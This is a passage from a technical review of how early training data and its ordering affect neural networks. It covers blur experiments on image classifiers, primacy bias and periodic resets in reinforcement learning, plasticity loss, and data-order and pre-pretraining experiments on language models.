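where $A$ is the sum of the learning rates during the window, $B$ the sum after it, and $c$ the strength of the pull. Later training wipes out most of an early shift, and a late window hardly moves the weight at all. With the original schedule, which starts at 0.05, and $c = 2.6$, a 40-epoch window leaves 26% of the full shift if it begins at epoch 0, 42% at epoch 30 and 4% at epoch 140. The value of $c$ was chosen to put the peak at epoch 30, so the calculation shows only that a falling rate could produce such a peak without any loss of plasticity.

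### Other faults, and faults in a few classes

Pawlak tested other kinds of image damage from a standard set, all at medium severity. Changes in brightness or colour saturation had no measurable effect on final accuracy. Fog, snow and several forms of blur lowered it by less than two percentage points, while pixelation, glass-like distortion and some kinds of noise lowered it more. The ranking changed with severity, as Gaussian noise did more harm than Gaussian blur or pixelation at medium severity but the least at the highest. As noise hides more of the picture, training becomes more like the original control with pure noise, from which networks recovered more easily.

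The size of the impairment also depends on the test. In *Mimicking Human Visual Development for Learning Robust Image Representations*, Raj and Gandhi (2025) argue that early blur can be useful, as a baby's poor eyesight may be. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs, using milder blur than the original experiment and reducing it in steps over the first 40 epochs. Error on clear pictures rose from 5.24% to 6.92%, but error on pictures damaged by noise, fog and other faults fell from 25.03% to 18.78%.

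Most of this benefit probably doesn't come from showing blurred pictures first. Raj and Gandhi kept some blurred pictures in the later training, and one picture in five was still blurred at the end. When they instead blurred a fifth of the pictures throughout training, the error on damaged pictures was 18.02%, compared with 17.58% for early blur in the same comparison. The 0.44 percentage point difference is about as large as the difference between their two figures for ordinary training, 25.03% and 24.60%.

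They also tried 20 epochs of strong blur, then switched abruptly to clear pictures, and report an error of 20.21% on the clear ones. They attribute this to the network forgetting what it learned from the blurred pictures. Forgetting would explain errors on blurred pictures better than errors on clear ones, and Achille and colleagues found severe harm only after 40 to 60 epochs, so the figure needs replication before anyone relies on it.

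Pawlak damaged the pictures of one, two, five or all ten classes early in training and left the rest clear. Afterwards, the networks often assigned pictures from the clear classes to the damaged ones. With five damaged classes, the networks often confused damaged and clear classes in both directions, but showed no such confusion among the clear classes.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to detect this. Each class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, so a network that gets ten percentage points worse on one class loses only one point overall. Finding the fault requires a table of which classes the network mistakes for which others.

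Pawlak also says that restarting the learning rate helps less with faults in a few classes, but he gives no figure. One possible reason is that damage confined to one class becomes a cue for that class. If only the cats are blurred, "blurred means cat" is a correct rule in the first phase. A forced-choice test with blurred pictures of trucks could show whether networks still rely on such a rule, by counting how often they answer "cat". If they do, the early damage would have left a lasting association between blur and cats as well as an impairment.

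### Critical or sensitive

The best evidence for a critical period is the original result at a constant learning rate, because the steps did not shrink after the blur was removed. But that rate was 0.001, a fiftieth of the starting rate in the main experiments, where the falling schedule takes about 128 epochs to get that low. The constant-rate run therefore doesn't show how much of the damage larger steps could repair.

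It does show that the blurred training made the weights harder to change. At a learning rate of 0.001, a network starting from random weights learned the clear pictures well, while one starting from blur-trained weights performed worse after the same number of epochs on clear pictures. Pawlak's restart is compatible with this, because steps large enough for a new network to learn can still be too small to overwrite features that an older network has already learned.

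Even a constant learning rate may not keep the steps equally effective. Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, explain that multiplying all the weights of some networks by the same number leaves their outputs unchanged. Layers that normalise their activations roughly have this property. What matters then is the size of a step relative to the weights, and for gradient descent the effective learning rate is

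$$\tilde{\eta} = \frac{\eta}{\|w\|^2}$$

In a network with normalisation, the gradient is always at right angles to the weights, so each step of plain gradient descent makes the weights slightly larger. This lowers the effective learning rate, which falls to a quarter if the weights double in size. The digit-reading network of Achille and colleagues used normalisation and a constant learning rate of 0.005, without weight decay, a common addition that pulls weights back towards zero. The effective rate in its normalised layers must therefore have fallen, though by an unknown amount. Their convolutional networks did use weight decay, so the effective rate there could have risen or fallen.

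Lyle and colleagues also tested the remedy on CIFAR-10. Here too, raising the effective learning rate removed the disadvantage of warm-started networks, which had first trained on only part of the data. When the researchers raised only the nominal rate and let the weights grow, the networks' features changed less and the networks recovered less well.

"Sensitive period" is therefore the better term for the blur experiment. Under the usual schedule, blur around epoch 30 does more lasting harm than the same amount of blur later, but a higher learning rate undoes most of the harm. Similarly, Knudsen's owls could acquire a normal map as adults, but only in a richer environment than a cage. The remaining evidence for "critical" is the small gap left after Pawlak's restart, which a longer or repeated restart might close. Pawlak measured only accuracy, so it is unknown whether the restarted networks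 developed the missing filters for fine detail or reached nearly the same accuracy without them.

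## Agents overtrained on their first experience, and repair by resetting

If what a reinforcement-learning agent learns first makes it act badly, it collects poor data, which can hold it back further. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines primacy bias as a tendency to overfit initial experiences in a way that damages later learning. The term comes from psychology, where it describes people who generalise from the first facts they hear and pay less attention to later ones. Harwani and Zheng use the term for language models whose early training text makes later text harder to fit.

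### The priming test

Many agents store every step they take in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it. Because the buffer starts empty, the agent draws its oldest steps most often. If it draws $b$ samples after every step, then over $T$ steps it draws step $i$ about

$$b \ln(T/i)$$

times. In a run of a million steps, the agent therefore trains on step 100 about 13 times as often as on step 500,000. Developers can also raise the replay ratio, the number of updates per step, to get more out of each experience.

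Nikishin and colleagues exaggerated this imbalance. They trained two agents to make a simulated four-legged robot run, using soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm. The control agent made one update per step. The other agent paused after collecting 100 data points, made 100,000 updates on them and then continued normally. Almost a million steps later, it still had not recovered. The control agent made about ten times as many updates over its whole run without harm, so the number of updates alone doesn't explain the damage to the other agent, which made its 100,000 updates on the same small sample.

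The researchers then checked whether such agents fail because they collect useless data. They trained an agent with nine updates per step, which performed poorly, and gave its replay buffer to a new agent with random weights. The new agent quickly approached the best possible performance, so the data were good enough to learn from and the fault was in the first agent's weights. In another task, an agent that earned almost no reward had reached the goal in about 2% of its attempts but had not learned from them. In Chan's example of the two doors, by contrast, the agent never sees the evidence that would correct it.

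### Periodic resets

The repair follows from this check. At regular intervals, Nikishin and colleagues reset the last layers of the network, or all of them, to new random weights and kept the replay buffer. They tested this with SAC, and with SPR and DrQ, which both learn from images.

| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Steps between resets | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
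| SPR, Atari games | last of 5 | 20,000 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated robots | all | 200,000 | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated robots | last 3 of 7 | 200,000 | 569 | 762 |

Each score is an average that leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for SAC but not for the other two. Resets helped more at higher replay ratios, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's score. Resets brought no major benefit on tasks where the ordinary agent already succeeded consistently.

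### Overfitting or runaway estimates

The success of resets doesn't show what had gone wrong in the weights, because a full reset removes every fault at once. Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, repeated the priming test on a simpler task, with 1,000 data points and up to 100,000 updates. They examined the critic, the part of the agent that estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total future reward after action $a$ in state $s$. Training moves this estimate towards

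$$r + \gamma Q(s', a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the next state, $a'$ the action the agent would take there, and $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards, here 0.99. If the agent has never tried $a'$, its value is a guess. A guess that is too high raises the target, which raises the estimate, which raises the next target.

During priming, the estimates grew far too large, even for actions in the data. An agent that had only overfitted those data would have estimated those actions correctly. Longer priming delayed learning. Many agents eventually recovered, but some remained stuck. The original agent might therefore also have recovered with more time, but the two tests used different tasks and amounts of data.

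Hussing and colleagues then rescaled the critic's features to a fixed length, which stopped the runaway growth. Even after 100,000 priming updates, the agent began learning immediately. In ordinary training, rescaling with 8 updates per step worked about as well as resetting with 32.

They also found that estimates could diverge at any point in ordinary training with a high replay ratio, which weakens the case for a sensitive period. A direct test would be to make the same 100,000 updates on 100 data points midway through training and check whether they did less damage than at the start.

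More recent experiments suggest that runaway estimates are only part of the problem. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, added random noise to what simulated robots observed. They measured a network's plasticity, its ability to learn from new data, by how much of its error on a small test task it could remove in a fixed number of updates. Plasticity loss was greatest early in training, but in the hardest noisy tasks runaway estimates became the main cause of failure. The advantage of resets grew with observation noise. At every level of observation noise, resets alone worked better than resets combined with layer normalisation, which rescales activations inside the network, but the combination worked better when the noise affected actions instead.

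### Warm-starting and shrink and perturb

Early training can also impair a classifier that keeps training on all its early data. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) warm-started an 18-layer network by training it on half of CIFAR-10 until it stopped improving, and then trained it on the whole set. They trained a control on the whole set from random weights. With plain gradient descent, the warm-started network classified 51.7% of new pictures correctly and the control 56.2%. With Adam, the figures were 74.4% and 78.0%. The accuracies are low for CIFAR-10, partly because Ash and Adams did not randomly alter the training pictures, as is usual.

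A few epochs on half the data were enough to do harm. Some combinations of learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting afresh, and the final weights barely resembled those from the first phase. These networks seem to have recovered by forgetting what they had learned. Logistic regression, a model with a single layer, suffered little or no harm from a warm start.

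Ash and Adams' repair, "shrink and perturb", keeps more of the earlier learning. Before training on the larger set, it multiplies every weight by the same fraction and adds a little random noise:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \lambda \theta_i + p_i, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1, \qquad p_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones on unchanged. In a ReLU network with $L$ layers and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by $\lambda$ (between 0 and 1) multiplies the outputs by $\lambda^L$, so the network ranks the classes in the same order but with less confidence. With three layers and $\lambda = 0.5$, a gap of 4 between two classes' outputs falls to 0.5. If there are only two classes, the confidence falls from 98% to 62%.

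Shrinking the weights helps by making the network less confident. A warm-started network already classifies the old pictures confidently, so they produce much smaller gradients than the new pictures do, and shrinking makes the gradients more equal. Networks treated this way generalised about as well as networks trained from scratch and fitted the training data much faster.

### Decline over a long series of tasks

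Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, studied a slower kind of damage. They paired the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to make thousands of small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. They trained a network on each task in turn, using 1,200 pictures for 250 epochs. The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task it did little better than a single-layer network, and at some learning rates it did worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

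In another experiment, an 18-layer network learned the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 five at a time and kept training on the old ones. Up to 40 classes, it outperformed networks retrained from scratch on the same classes, but by the end its accuracy was 5% lower than theirs. How well it recognised a class did not correlate with when that class was added, so it did not favour the classes it learned first.

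Such a decline should appear after enough training, whatever data came first. If early data causes the harm instead, changing that data while keeping the amount of training fixed should change the outcome. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) suggests that primacy bias could be a case of general decline, because an agent's behaviour keeps changing and its training is never really one fixed task. That may be true of some long runs, but it doesn't fit the priming test, where the control agent made far more updates without harm, and it doesn't easily explain the harm from a warm start of only a few epochs.

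General decline also affects language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its error fell. Learning other languages helped the larger models with Vietnamese at first, but all the models eventually became slower to learn it. The number of five-billion-token blocks before the decline began was about

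$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5} \, P^{0.83}$$

for a model with $P$ parameters outside its vocabulary table. Doubling the size therefore delays the decline by about 77%. Extrapolating to a billion parameters, well beyond the largest model they trained, which had 314 million, puts the onset at 1.8 trillion tokens. The effect was small, and the fit was imperfect. Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so abrupt changes of language are not necessary for it.

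### Dormant units, growing weights and lost rank

One suspected cause of lost plasticity is that some units stop contributing. *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) defines a unit as dormant if its average activation, divided by the average for its layer, falls below a threshold, often 0.1. A ReLU that outputs zero for every input also receives no gradient, so ordinary training cannot adjust its incoming weights.

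In agents playing Atari games, the number of dormant units rose throughout training, and it rose faster at higher replay ratios. Changing targets appear to be the main reason. In a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the number of dormant units fell when the labels stayed fixed and jumped whenever the researchers shuffled them. Removing dormant units didn't affect the agents' performance, so the agents were no longer using those units.

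Sokar and colleagues' repair, ReDo, gives dormant units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero, so the units don't disturb the output but can start learning again. On 17 Atari games with one update per step, ReDo outperformed periodic resets.

Continual backpropagation, the method of Dohare and colleagues, does something similar in small steps. It keeps a running score of each unit's usefulness,

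$$u_i \leftarrow 0.99\,u_i + 0.01\,|h_i| \sum_k |w_{ik}|$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's activation and $w_{ik}$ are its outgoing weights. From time to time, it replaces the unit with the lowest score. In one layer of 512 units, this happened about once every 200 updates. New units have a grace period, because with outgoing weights of zero they would otherwise have the lowest score and be the next to go. The method prevented the decline on CIFAR-100 and left almost no dead units.

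Growing weights, which lower the effective learning rate in normalised layers, may be another cause. Weight decay and shrink-and-perturb counter this growth directly, but they can shrink the weights too much. When Dohare and colleagues trained a simulated ant to walk, weight decay kept the weights so small that the ant could not commit to good behaviour. Continual backpropagation with slight weight decay kept the average weight size nearly constant, and the ant kept improving.

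The remaining suspect is a loss of variety among the features. If 512 units all respond to the same property of the input, later layers have only one feature to work with. To measure this, Dohare and colleagues record the units' activations for many inputs in a matrix and compute its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which give the strength of the independent patterns in it. Their "stable rank" is the smallest $k$ for which

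$$\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \sigma_i}{\sum_{j} \sigma_j} > 0.99$$

The rank fell sharply in the ordinary network on CIFAR-100 and less with shrink and perturb, whose noise pushes similar units apart. It stayed high with continual backpropagation, which adds new random features. A full reset restores all three properties to their starting values, but resetting only the last layer does not change dormant or redundant units in earlier layers.

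None of these properties explains every case. *Understanding plasticity in neural networks* (2023) describes some learning problems in which larger weights go with more plasticity and others in which they go with less. The relationships between plasticity and feature rank, and between plasticity and the number of inactive units, also reverse across problems. In language models, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues found that a 106-million-parameter model kept losing plasticity while its weights shrank, and that a 12-million-parameter model lost plasticity without a continuing rise in dormant units.

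*Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) almost eliminated plasticity loss on artificial test problems by treating several mechanisms together, which suggests that it has several causes. According to *AltNet* (2025), the precise cause is still unknown.

### Reinforcement learning of language models

Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* that pretraining acts as an early experience that limits what reinforcement learning can teach. They first tested the idea on small networks that recognize handwritten digits, with some digits rare in pretraining. The more uneven the mix of digits in pretraining, the longer the networks took to learn the rare ones through rewards.

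They then trained a language model with three billion parameters on mathematics problems and measured Pass@128, the share of problems it solves at least once in 128 attempts. This measure is generous, since a problem that a model solves in 1% of attempts has a 72% chance of counting as solved. The original model scored 68.8% on a set of olympiad problems. It scored 66.4% after 512 training steps on easy problems, and 69.9% after 512 steps on hard ones.

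Longer training on hard problems lowered the overall score because the model forgot how to solve easier ones. But its score on problems the original model had never solved kept rising. The model could still learn, so its slow progress isn't evidence of a critical period.

The main obstacle may be sampling rather than the weights. A model trained on its own answers gets few rewards on problems it rarely solves. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) gives this kind of sampling as the reason that training disproportionately reinforces problems the model could solve at the start. Such a model is more like the agent that never opens the better door than the primed robot.

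In reinforcement learning for language models, a "reset" can work without new random weights. Training often subtracts a penalty from the reward, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, which grows as the model $\pi$ moves away from an earlier copy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) reports that this penalty can come to outweigh the reward and stall learning after a few hundred steps. When runs stalled or became unstable in *Scaling Up RL* (2025), the developers replaced the old copy with a more recent one and cleared the optimiser's running averages. Training could then continue, which suggests that the training objective and the optimiser, rather than rigid weights, had caused at least some of the trouble.

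### The price of a reset

Every reset of the kind Nikishin and colleagues used makes the agent temporarily worse. On one running task, the agent needed a few thousand steps to regain its previous level. This drop hardly matters in a simulation, but it could be dangerous in a machine already in use. Resetting the networks in an ensemble one at a time can reduce the drop, but it requires training several networks.

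Recovery is fast only because the replay buffer preserves the experience. When Nikishin and colleagues also emptied the buffer at intervals, performance suffered badly. The buffer doesn't have to be complete, since DrQ benefited from resets while keeping only its latest 100,000 steps. But if a skill depends on data that nobody kept, a full reset erases the only remaining record of it. Fully resetting a pretrained language model would mean repeating its pretraining. Shrink-and-perturb and continual backpropagation suit such cases better because they keep much of the existing network, although they can't restore anything it has already lost.

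A reset also can't resolve an ambiguity in the data, because the agent learns from the same rewards again. Rewards for reaching red balls, for example, don't determine whether the agent should seek red objects or balls of any colour.

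## Language models given their training data in different orders

If early text makes later text harder to learn, a model will learn less than it could from the extra code and mathematics that developers often add late in pretraining. Harwani and Zheng looked for such an effect in networks of different sizes. They measured the lasting gap in error between two copies of a network, one trained on other data first and one on the target data first. They call this gap primacy sensitivity, written $\Delta_{\text{prim}}(N)$ for a network with $N$ weights. If a bad start harms large networks less, the gap should shrink as $N$ grows.

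### Random labels first

Harwani and Zheng began by training image classifiers with two hidden layers to recognise handwritten digits, clothing or Japanese characters. One copy first trained for 30,000 updates on pictures with random labels, which stayed fixed so that the network could memorise them. The other copy spent those updates on correct labels. Both then trained for another 120,000 updates, three quarters on correct labels and a quarter on a new set of randomly labelled pictures.

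Narrow networks that had started with random labels ended up less accurate. This gap shrank sharply as the layers became wider, and in the widest networks the order hardly mattered. By the end, the narrow networks had also become much worse at reproducing the early random labels, so the early data reduced their accuracy even though they no longer gave the early answers.

Achille and colleagues found no lasting harm when they shuffled the class names. Shuffling the names still leaves all the cats under one label, so the features that separate cats from trucks remain useful. When each picture gets a separate random label, learning those features doesn't help the network. Harwani and Zheng also gave the two tasks separate output layers, so conflict between the two sets of labels can't explain the harm.

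To see what had changed in the hidden layers, they listed the units that responded most strongly to the randomly labelled pictures after the first phase ($A$) and those that responded most strongly to the target pictures at the end ($B$). They measured the overlap as

$$R = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If two lists of 10 units have 4 in common, $R$ is 4/16, or 0.25. The overlap was largest in narrow networks and generally fell with width, as the gap did. Adding units wouldn't lower the overlap by itself, because two random selections of a tenth of the units overlap by about 0.05 at any reasonable width. Harwani and Zheng infer that wide networks learn the new task with spare units, while narrow ones must repurpose units that the random labels shaped. The evidence is a correlation, and it is weaker when they count only the most active units, because the overlap then rises again in larger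 networks.

### Other text before English

The language models had about 100 million, 500 million or one billion parameters. Each started training on English or on one other type of text, either code, mathematics, German or Finnish. In the second half of training, three of every four updates used English and the fourth used the other text. Harwani and Zheng repeated this with two English collections, one of web pages and one of simple stories.

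At all three sizes, the models that started with other text finished with a higher loss on English. Harwani and Zheng plot the gap as a percentage of the English-first loss and describe it as substantial, though it varied with the kind of early text. When they reversed the roles, they found that training on English first also impaired later learning of the other text. This reversed order is closer to how developers usually order their data.

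These runs don't show whether larger language models are less sensitive to order, because the larger models also trained for longer (86,000 updates for the largest and 18,000 for the smallest). Harwani and Zheng chose this so that every model would be short of capacity for its data, but the amount of text grew more slowly than model size. The smallest model read about 2.9 bytes per parameter and the largest about 1.4, where a byte is roughly one letter of English. A model with almost as many parameters as letters of training text may not be short of capacity, so the gap could have another cause.

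### Exposure Therapy

Harwani and Zheng's fix, Exposure Therapy, mixes some of the later data into training from the start. At each step, the training program has a set chance, 30% in the main runs, of replacing the scheduled batch with one from a fixed sample of the target text. The sample contains a tenth of the target collection, and its examples also stay in the ordinary training data. The method therefore needs no new text or extra steps. It continues through both halves of training because nobody knows when the sensitive period, if there is one, ends.

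In the one-billion-parameter models, Exposure Therapy lowered the loss on English for every kind of early text and both English collections. It also lowered the combined loss on English and the other text, so the models did not improve on English by getting worse on the other text. The smaller models showed the same pattern. In a separate experiment with text classifiers, Harwani and Zheng looked for the lowest exposure rate that restored 90% of a target-first model's accuracy. The smallest classifiers needed 20% to 30%, and the largest needed little or none.

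### Order or amount

The English-first models also read more English than the others, and Exposure Therapy has the same side effect.

| Training | English share of all updates | Loss on English | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 87.5% | lower than with other text first | generally the highest |
| Other text first | 37.5% | highest | generally lower than English first |
| Other text first, with Exposure Therapy | about 56% | lower than without the therapy | lower than without the therapy |

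The amount of English alone could produce this pattern, because more English lowers the English loss. The combined loss weights the two kinds of text equally, so it should be lowest when training divides its updates most evenly between them, as in Exposure Therapy.

Harwani and Zheng's defence is that learning had largely levelled off by the end of each half. This is convincing for the image classifiers, which made at least 90,000 updates on correctly labelled pictures in either order, compared with 120,000 for the group with more. It is less convincing for the language models. The largest was trained on about 0.5 billion bytes of English if it started with other text and 1.2 billion if it started with English, and a language model can keep improving slowly over far more text than that. The learning rate also stayed constant after a short warm-up. At a constant rate, the loss can flatten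 because the steps are too large, then fall again when the rate is lowered. The final test used only about 50,000 bytes of English, so a slow improvement would be hard to detect.

Another of their experiments gives the argument some support. They trained 100-million-parameter models on English first, then only on the target text. Exposure Therapy raised the target's share of updates from 50% to 65%, but the extra training on the target made little difference to the loss on code or mathematics. It did lower the loss on German and Finnish, which have less structure in common with English. Early training on English may have impaired the learning of unfamiliar languages, or unfamiliar languages may just take more data to learn.

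The comparison also lacks a model that skipped the first half of training. Early code might help a model learn English, but less than early English does. The gap would then be positive even though the code did no harm.

A better test would train two models on equal amounts of English and German in opposite orders, then give both the same long stage of mixed text with a falling learning rate. A third model would train only on that final stage, to show whether either early text did any harm. To test the repair, one model would get a quarter English in the first half of training and three quarters in the second, while another would get no English in the first half and only English in the second. Both would spend half their updates on English, and an identical final stage would keep differences in how recently they saw it from determining the result.

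Other claims about early exposure also have trouble separating timing from dose. Datology AI, a data curation company with a commercial interest in the result, reports that adding 1% to 5% of specialised text to pretraining lowers the loss after fine-tuning on chemistry, symbolic music or mathematical proofs. But this also exposes the models to the specialised text more often. Replaying general text during fine-tuning didn't remove the advantage, which suggests that preventing forgetting is not the whole explanation.

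In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), language models learned a skill after pretraining and then trained on something else. Their performance right after learning the skill did not reliably predict how much of it they kept. Two models with the same English loss at the end of training could therefore still differ in how easily they lose their English in later training.

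### Early brackets

Early training data can help even when it resembles nothing in the target text. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained language models on formal languages (meaningless strings of symbols that follow fixed rules) before training them on web text. They call this first stage pre-pretraining. Unlike Harwani and Zheng, they included a model that skipped the early stage.

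Their most useful language consisted of brackets of 64 types. Every opening bracket needed a matching closing one, but pairs could cross, as in `([)]`. A model with 160 million parameters that trained on these strings for 500 steps and then on web text for 10,000 ended with a lower loss on web text than a model without the early stage. It also did better than a model that spent the 500 steps on additional web text. The amount of web text can't explain this second result, since the bracket model trained on it for 500 fewer steps.

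A one-billion-parameter model trained first on brackets needed 1.10 billion tokens in total to reach the loss that ordinary training reached after 1.63 billion, or 33% fewer. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of web text.

Random strings instead raised the final loss above that of a model with no early stage. A language in which the second half of each string repeats the first, such as 123123, did not lower the loss at any length of training. Even the useful languages did harm when the early stage lasted too long. As Hu and colleagues lengthened it from 500 to 4,000 steps, the final loss followed a rough U shape, and for crossing brackets it was lowest at 500 steps.

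The matching rule seems to matter. Hu and colleagues generated strings with the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples as the bracket strings, but without the rule. All of them helped less than real brackets, and strings that matched only the frequencies of single symbols helped least. The researchers suggest that a formal language transfers well if it has nested structure, like clauses within clauses, and if the model can learn rules that also work for longer strings. Properly nested brackets of many types don't meet the second condition, according to their theoretical classification, but still worked better than extra web text, so meeting it may increase the benefit without being necessary for one.

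The model also kept using attention heads from the early bracket training after it had learned English. Attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. After bracket training, Hu and colleagues identified the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. Once the model had learned English, they switched off the other half. The model predicted English better with only the bracket heads than with only a random half of the heads or only the other half.

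In the image classifiers with random labels, reusing early units went with worse performance, but overlap is not harmful in itself. Heads that learned to match brackets may also help link a subject to a distant verb, whereas a unit that helped memorise random labels is of little use for recognising digits.

### The same warm-up at different times

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, varied when a model trained on data describing a stack, while keeping the amount of that data fixed. A stack is a list in which each removal takes the newest item. After "add A, add B, remove, add C", the stack contains A and C, and the model has to predict these contents. This warm-up was about 1% of the tokens. The model then trained on educational web text and finally on a set of questions.

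MuSiQue is a collection of questions that take several steps to answer, such as finding who directed a film and then where that person was born. The warm-up raised a 135-million-parameter model's score on it by 3.9 points, where the score measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one. The gain was concentrated in questions where each step depends on the one before. Loss on web text was about the same for this model and slightly worse for one with 360 million parameters, so a comparison based only on loss, like Harwani and Zheng's, would not have shown the benefit.

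The benefit of warming up on the stack task disappeared when each removal took the oldest item instead of the newest. Models with this altered warm-up answered questions worse than models with no warm-up, although they predicted web text about equally well. The benefit of the stack task was also not simply due to better-sized weights. On an artificial task that required following a chain of links, networks with intact stack-trained weights learned faster than networks whose stack-trained weights had been randomly rearranged.

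To test timing, Shinnick and colleagues placed the stack training before the web text, after it, or a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. The gain was largest when the stack training came first and smaller when it interrupted the web text. Stack training at the end brought no average gain at any learning rate they tried. The early advantage was still present after 2.7 billion tokens of web text.

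This is good evidence for a sensitive period in a small language model, but why the timing matters is less clear. A late stack phase may teach the model just as much but also disrupt what it has learned from web text. On the link-following task, a model given stack training after the web text was less accurate on the longest chains than a model with no stack training. Training on an unrelated task at the same points and for the same length of time would show how much of the difference comes from disruption.

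These experiments suggest that early data help when they train a computation the model can reuse on later data, and when they make up a small part of the run. The random labels and random strings did not train such a computation. German and code surely have something in common with English, but they made up half of Harwani and Zheng's runs, while the brackets made up 2% or 3% of the one-billion-parameter model's run. Nobody has tested both kinds of data over the full range of amounts, so a brief start in German might still help a model learn English.

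### Which data matter at each stage

Comparing many training orders is expensive. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, instead estimated the influence of individual examples from finished runs. They used Pythia, a family of language models whose developers published 154 checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from each run. If an update changes the weights $\theta_t$ by $\Delta_t$, and the run ends at $\theta^*$, the contribution of the update is the fall in squared distance to the end:

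$$\|\theta^* - \theta_t\|^2 - \|\theta^* - \theta_{t+1}\|^2 = 2\Delta_t^\top(\theta^* - \theta_t) - \|\Delta_t\|^2$$

Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and finishes at 10. A step from 0 to 1 contributes 100 − 81 = 19, while a step from 9 to 10 contributes only 1.

Although this formula favours steps far from the end, the average contribution in a 1.4-billion-parameter model peaked around step 40,000 of 143,000. Until about step 70,000, at most about 1% of examples pushed the weights away from their final values, compared with 8% to 10% near the end. Literature contributed relatively more early in training, and text about science and technology more later on. Pythia's developers had shuffled the data, so this shift did not come from a planned order. A text's contribution depended on what the model had already learned. Nishida and colleagues found broadly the same shift in 18 runs with different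 model sizes, starting weights and data orders.

The late peak is not strong evidence against an early sensitive period. Nishida and colleagues' formula treats the end point as fixed, so it leaves out any influence early examples could have on which end point a run reaches. Their estimates are also least accurate early in training. In a small model, the correlation with exact values was 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, compared with 0.95 just after step 100,000.

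### Features followed across checkpoints

To find out what survives from early training, researchers can follow individual features from one checkpoint to the next. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, did this with a crosscoder, an additional network that describes the activations at many checkpoints using a single list of features. For an input $x$, it computes one set of feature strengths $f(x)$ and uses them to reconstruct the activations at each checkpoint $c$:

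$$\hat{a}_c(x) = W_c f(x) + b_c$$

Each column of the matrix $W_c$ corresponds to one feature. The column's length indicates how strongly the model represents the feature at that checkpoint, and its direction is the feature's direction in activation space.

The features that existed before training mostly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, and the majority of them were present in more than 60% of the 32 checkpoints. That figure understates how long they lasted, because Ge and colleagues took 11 of their checkpoints from before step 1,000. A feature that forms at step 1,000 and lasts to the end appears in only 21 of 32 checkpoints, or 66%.

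Around step 1,000, most of the features that survived turned almost at right angles to their earlier direction, and after that they rotated slowly. A linear probe fitted before the turn could therefore fail afterwards even if the model still represented the same property.

Harwani and Zheng's results may mostly describe a stage of learning before the lasting features of a fully trained model have formed. By step 1,000, a Pythia model has trained on about 2.1 billion tokens, more than their largest model trained on in its whole run. The two timescales don't match exactly, because their model made far more updates on less text.

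A model can represent a feature without relying on it. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) estimated how much each feature helped models choose a verb form that agrees with its subject. In a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, features that detect particular word fragments, such as "-ans", became less important during training, while those that detect grammatical classes, such as prepositions and plural nouns, became more important. The grammatical features kept gaining importance after accuracy levelled off at about four billion tokens.

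A few features were important after one billion tokens, hardly important after four billion, and important again after 286 billion. One responded to the fragment "man", and its relative importance at the three checkpoints was 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46. This could be an early feature that went out of use and came back. But most features with this pattern were hard to interpret, and the method only approximates their causal effect, so the evidence for a hidden trace is weak.

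Researchers who date learning by a model's answers can also date it too late. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the readout, the final matrix that turns a model's activations into a score for each possible next token. At step 1,000, a Pythia model scored "is" higher than "are" as the next word after "The keys to the cabinet". With the same activations but the readout from the end of training, it scored "are" higher, so the activations already contained information that the early readout failed to use.

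To test whether the readout's timing matters, He and colleagues trained small models from scratch that differed only in the readout's learning rate. Models with a higher rate began to express what their activations contained earlier in training, but their final loss was almost the same. The researchers trained each model only once.

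## Speech models that lose their first language

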